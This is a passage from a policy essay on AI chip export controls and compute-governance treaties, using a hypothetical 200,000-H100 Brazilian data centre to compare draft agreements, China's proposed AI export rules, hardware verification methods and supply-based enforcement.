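Brazil could use the site mainly to run existing models, with inspectors watching. That might satisfy a government that wants AI for hospitals and schools, but not one that wants a national AI developer.

Countries that stayed out would lose more than chips. Another draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would deny non-members any chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the more detailed draft explains that members could also use sanctions against states developing superintelligence. If other methods failed, they could carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to stop such development.)

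Any agreement would also have to cover Taiwan, which could not easily sign as a state. The 2025 draft suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

The table compares the results for Brazil. The certification row assumes that suppliers must approve sales to a certified country, a stronger rule than any of these proposals contains.

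| Treaty | Who decides on the 200,000 chips | Ground for the decision | After a change of government in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| No export clause | BIS | US security and foreign policy | BIS can change its terms at any time |
| Duty to control exports | BIS, and other suppliers should not undercut a refusal | Criteria that BIS chooses | BIS can tighten its terms but must keep some control |
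| Fixed criteria | BIS, subject to appeal | The list in the treaty | The list stays, and a wrongful refusal is a breach |
| Binding certification | International body | Its inspectors' findings | The US must approve the sale or break the treaty |
| The 2025 draft agreement | Technical body, with US and Chinese vetoes | Compliance, with a presumption of approval | The new administration can use its veto |

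### The chips that suppliers keep

An American company needs no export licence to install a million H100s in Texas, so a treaty that works only through export licences would exempt data centres in the exporting countries. Fixed licensing criteria and a right to appeal would help Brazil get chips, but they would not limit what the United States does at home.

Belfield expects critics to compare such an agreement with the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons that others must renounce. Large buyers such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the limits. Belfield replies that export controls already affect the whole world and have bipartisan US support, so an agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to earn access. This is a good reply to China, which already faces strict controls, but it is less persuasive for Poland, which can currently buy H100s without a licence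 and would face a new condition.

The 2025 draft goes furthest in holding suppliers to the same limits as everyone else. Members would track chips from the factory to the data centre, and the ban on large training runs would apply in California as well as São Paulo. Every member would have 120 days to move any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents into a declared site. That threshold is about a hundredth of what the Diffusion Rule let a middle-tier buyer order each year without a licence. But American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any training run above 10^22 operations in any member state, and no other country's inspectors would have that power.

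Trager and colleagues propose that certified countries refuse to import products with any AI from an uncertified country in their supply chain. This would give recipients leverage over a supplier. If the United States failed to regulate its own developers, it could lose certification, and other countries could close their markets to its AI products. Brazil alone might not dare to do this while waiting for American chips, but the threat would be more serious from the EU or a large group of countries.

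Powerful states might not join an organisation that could rule against them. Trager and colleagues suggest several ways to give these states more influence, such as permanent board seats or votes weighted by the size of their economies. The IAEA reserves places on its board for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Such concessions make suppliers more likely to join, but they also reduce the chance that the organisation will rule against a supplier.

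Governments may also be lenient towards companies they see as national champions. O'Keefe acknowledges this, and adds that asking a government to regulate its own AI projects may be harder than asking it to regulate private ones.

### A second supplier with its own terms

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use those models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would have a simpler licensing process. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse.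 ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

Under the draft, as under American policy, the exporter would decide which technologies need permission, and a recipient government would have no agreed right to a licence. If Brazil wanted to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers, it could not escape supplier-imposed duties by turning to China. It might also face incompatible terms from the two countries. For example, if the United States revived the Diffusion Rule's condition against depending on Chinese chips and network equipment, a Brazilian operator could have trouble combining American chips with Chinese cluster technology.

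The controls also affect open-weight models, the usual fallback for countries that lose access to American models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe open-weight models as more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. Under the Chinese draft, models that are already public would stay available, but future releases might need a licence from Beijing, even if the process was simple.

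A buyer usually has more choice when two suppliers have separate rules, which weakens any treaty duty that only one of them enforces. O'Keefe concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China could join.

Belfield thought in 2025 that this was years or even decades away. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one company. Stockpiling would not help a buyer for long either, because chips soon become outdated.

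These are good reasons to expect the United States to keep its leverage over developers of the most advanced models. They apply less to a country that mainly wants to run existing models. Huawei's chips may already be fast enough for that country, if Huawei can make enough of them.

Commey gives a simple way to see how quickly a second source matters. The model is about access to AI models, but the arithmetic also works for chips if each source has a constant and independent chance of becoming available. The average wait is:

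1 ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂)

Here each λ is the rate at which one source becomes available. If smuggling or weaker substitutes gave Brazil a rate of 0.2 a year, it would wait five years on average. Adding a Chinese supplier with a rate of 0.3 would cut the average wait to two years. These rates are only illustrative, but they show why a supplier's threat can become much weaker well before a rival matches its best products.

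A treaty that includes both suppliers would avoid this problem. The 2025 draft does so by giving China the same position as the United States. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely, because of the two countries' rivalry, China's objections to the chip controls and Western fears of Chinese espionage. So the treaty with the most durable leverage may be the hardest to negotiate. It would also be less attractive to Brazil, which could no longer get a better offer from one supplier by threatening to buy from the other.

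### What inspectors could check

Brazil could easily prove that it had a large data centre. At roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 200,000 H100s would draw about 260 megawatts, which is hard to hide. According to the 2025 draft, sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. The draft describes detection as uncertain for sites with 1,000 chips and likely to be difficult below 100.

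Inspectors would have more trouble finding out what the chips were doing. Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor or control computing hardware, some of which are available now, such as power meters and cloud providers' billing records. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy on ten types of model. But they tested it with cooperating operators, and nobody has systematically measured how well it works when an operator disguises a training run.

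Even that accuracy could produce many false alarms. If 10 of every 1,000 jobs at the Brazilian site were training runs, and the software was right 95% of the time for both kinds of job, it would flag nine or ten real training runs and about 50 other jobs:

5% × 990 ≈ 50

Inspectors would have to investigate about 60 alarms, five-sixths of them false. They could do this at one site, but less easily at hundreds.

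Some of the tools a treaty most needs do not yet exist in a usable form, including meters inside the chip that count its operations, mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that blocks forbidden uses. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started in 2026, the hardware would be in wide use between about 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated for roughly the same length of time, so suppliers might start to lose the power to enforce a treaty at about the time they gain the means to verify it.

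Until then, inspectors would have to rely on more intrusive or cruder methods. The 2025 draft allows continuous on-site inspection, cameras and repeat runs of declared work. If inspectors could not confirm that a site was complying, the operator would have to switch off the chips there.

The draft also suggests slowing the connections between chips, so the chips could run models but not train large ones. This may not work for long. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which developers trained models over connections about a hundred times slower than previously needed, with similar results.

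Another option is "offline licensing", in which each chip has a budget of operations and stops or slows down when it runs out. The budget alone would not distinguish ordinary use from a dangerous training run. A 90-day licence for the Brazilian site at 40% of peak speed would have to cover:

200,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^26 operations

That is enough to answer a great many questions from doctors and teachers, or to train six models at the Diffusion Rule's old threshold for model weights.

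Offline licensing would also give a supplier power over chips it had already delivered. If the United States issued the licences, a new administration could shut down the whole site by declining to renew them. Brazil would have reason to insist that an international body issue them, or that several governments share control. In the 2025 draft, the council could disable chips remotely when inspectors could not verify compliance. That is a useful safeguard if Brazil is cheating, but Brazil would also need to trust the two governments on the council.

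### Supply as the enforcement that treaties lack

Supporters of using chip supply in a treaty can accept many of these problems and reply that other treaties are often much weaker. Punishing a state that breaks its promises takes political effort, and each of the other parties would rather leave it to someone else. A supplier can respond to a breach by withholding the next shipment, which requires neither soldiers nor the offender's agreement.

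Some evidence supports this view. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties which found that those with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. In aviation, for example, the United States checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar their airlines if they do not, so governments have a reason to comply even though the international aviation body cannot fine them.

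Trager and colleagues would make the penalty nearly automatic. To be certified, each country would have to write the restrictions on trade with uncertified countries into its own law. If Brazil lost its certification, its suppliers' governments would have to act to keep trading with it, rather than to stop as they normally would. The weakness is that if one important market left the system, others might follow.

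A restriction that Congress had written into statute would be harder for an administration to drop than the Diffusion Rule was, and other treaty members could object if it tried. The United States would also have less freedom to overlook a breach by a country helping it in a war.

Suppliers would still have little leverage over chips that Brazil already had. If Brazil expelled the inspectors after receiving all 200,000, suppliers could deny it newer chips, and the site would gradually become less competitive. In the meantime, Brazil could exceed the draft's training limit several times a day. Suppliers could reduce this risk by delivering the chips in stages, for example 50,000 a year, and shipping the next batch only after a satisfactory inspection.

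The United States also could not be punished through its own leverage over supply. Belfield notes that US allies could withhold chips and chipmaking machines from an American AI project that shut them out. In theory, they could do the same if the United States broke a treaty. But Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies could take the risk, because they depend on the United States for their defence.

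The reply is therefore strongest when the danger comes from recipients. If Brazil broke its promises, a treaty could deprive it of something valuable. If the United States refused chips to a compliant Brazil, or ignored the safety rules in its own data centres, the other members would need a different penalty. They could close their markets to American AI products, as Trager and colleagues suggest, or suspend the inspections that the United States wanted. Either penalty would hurt more if many countries imposed it together, so recipients would have reason to negotiate as a group before any of them accepted a supplier's terms.
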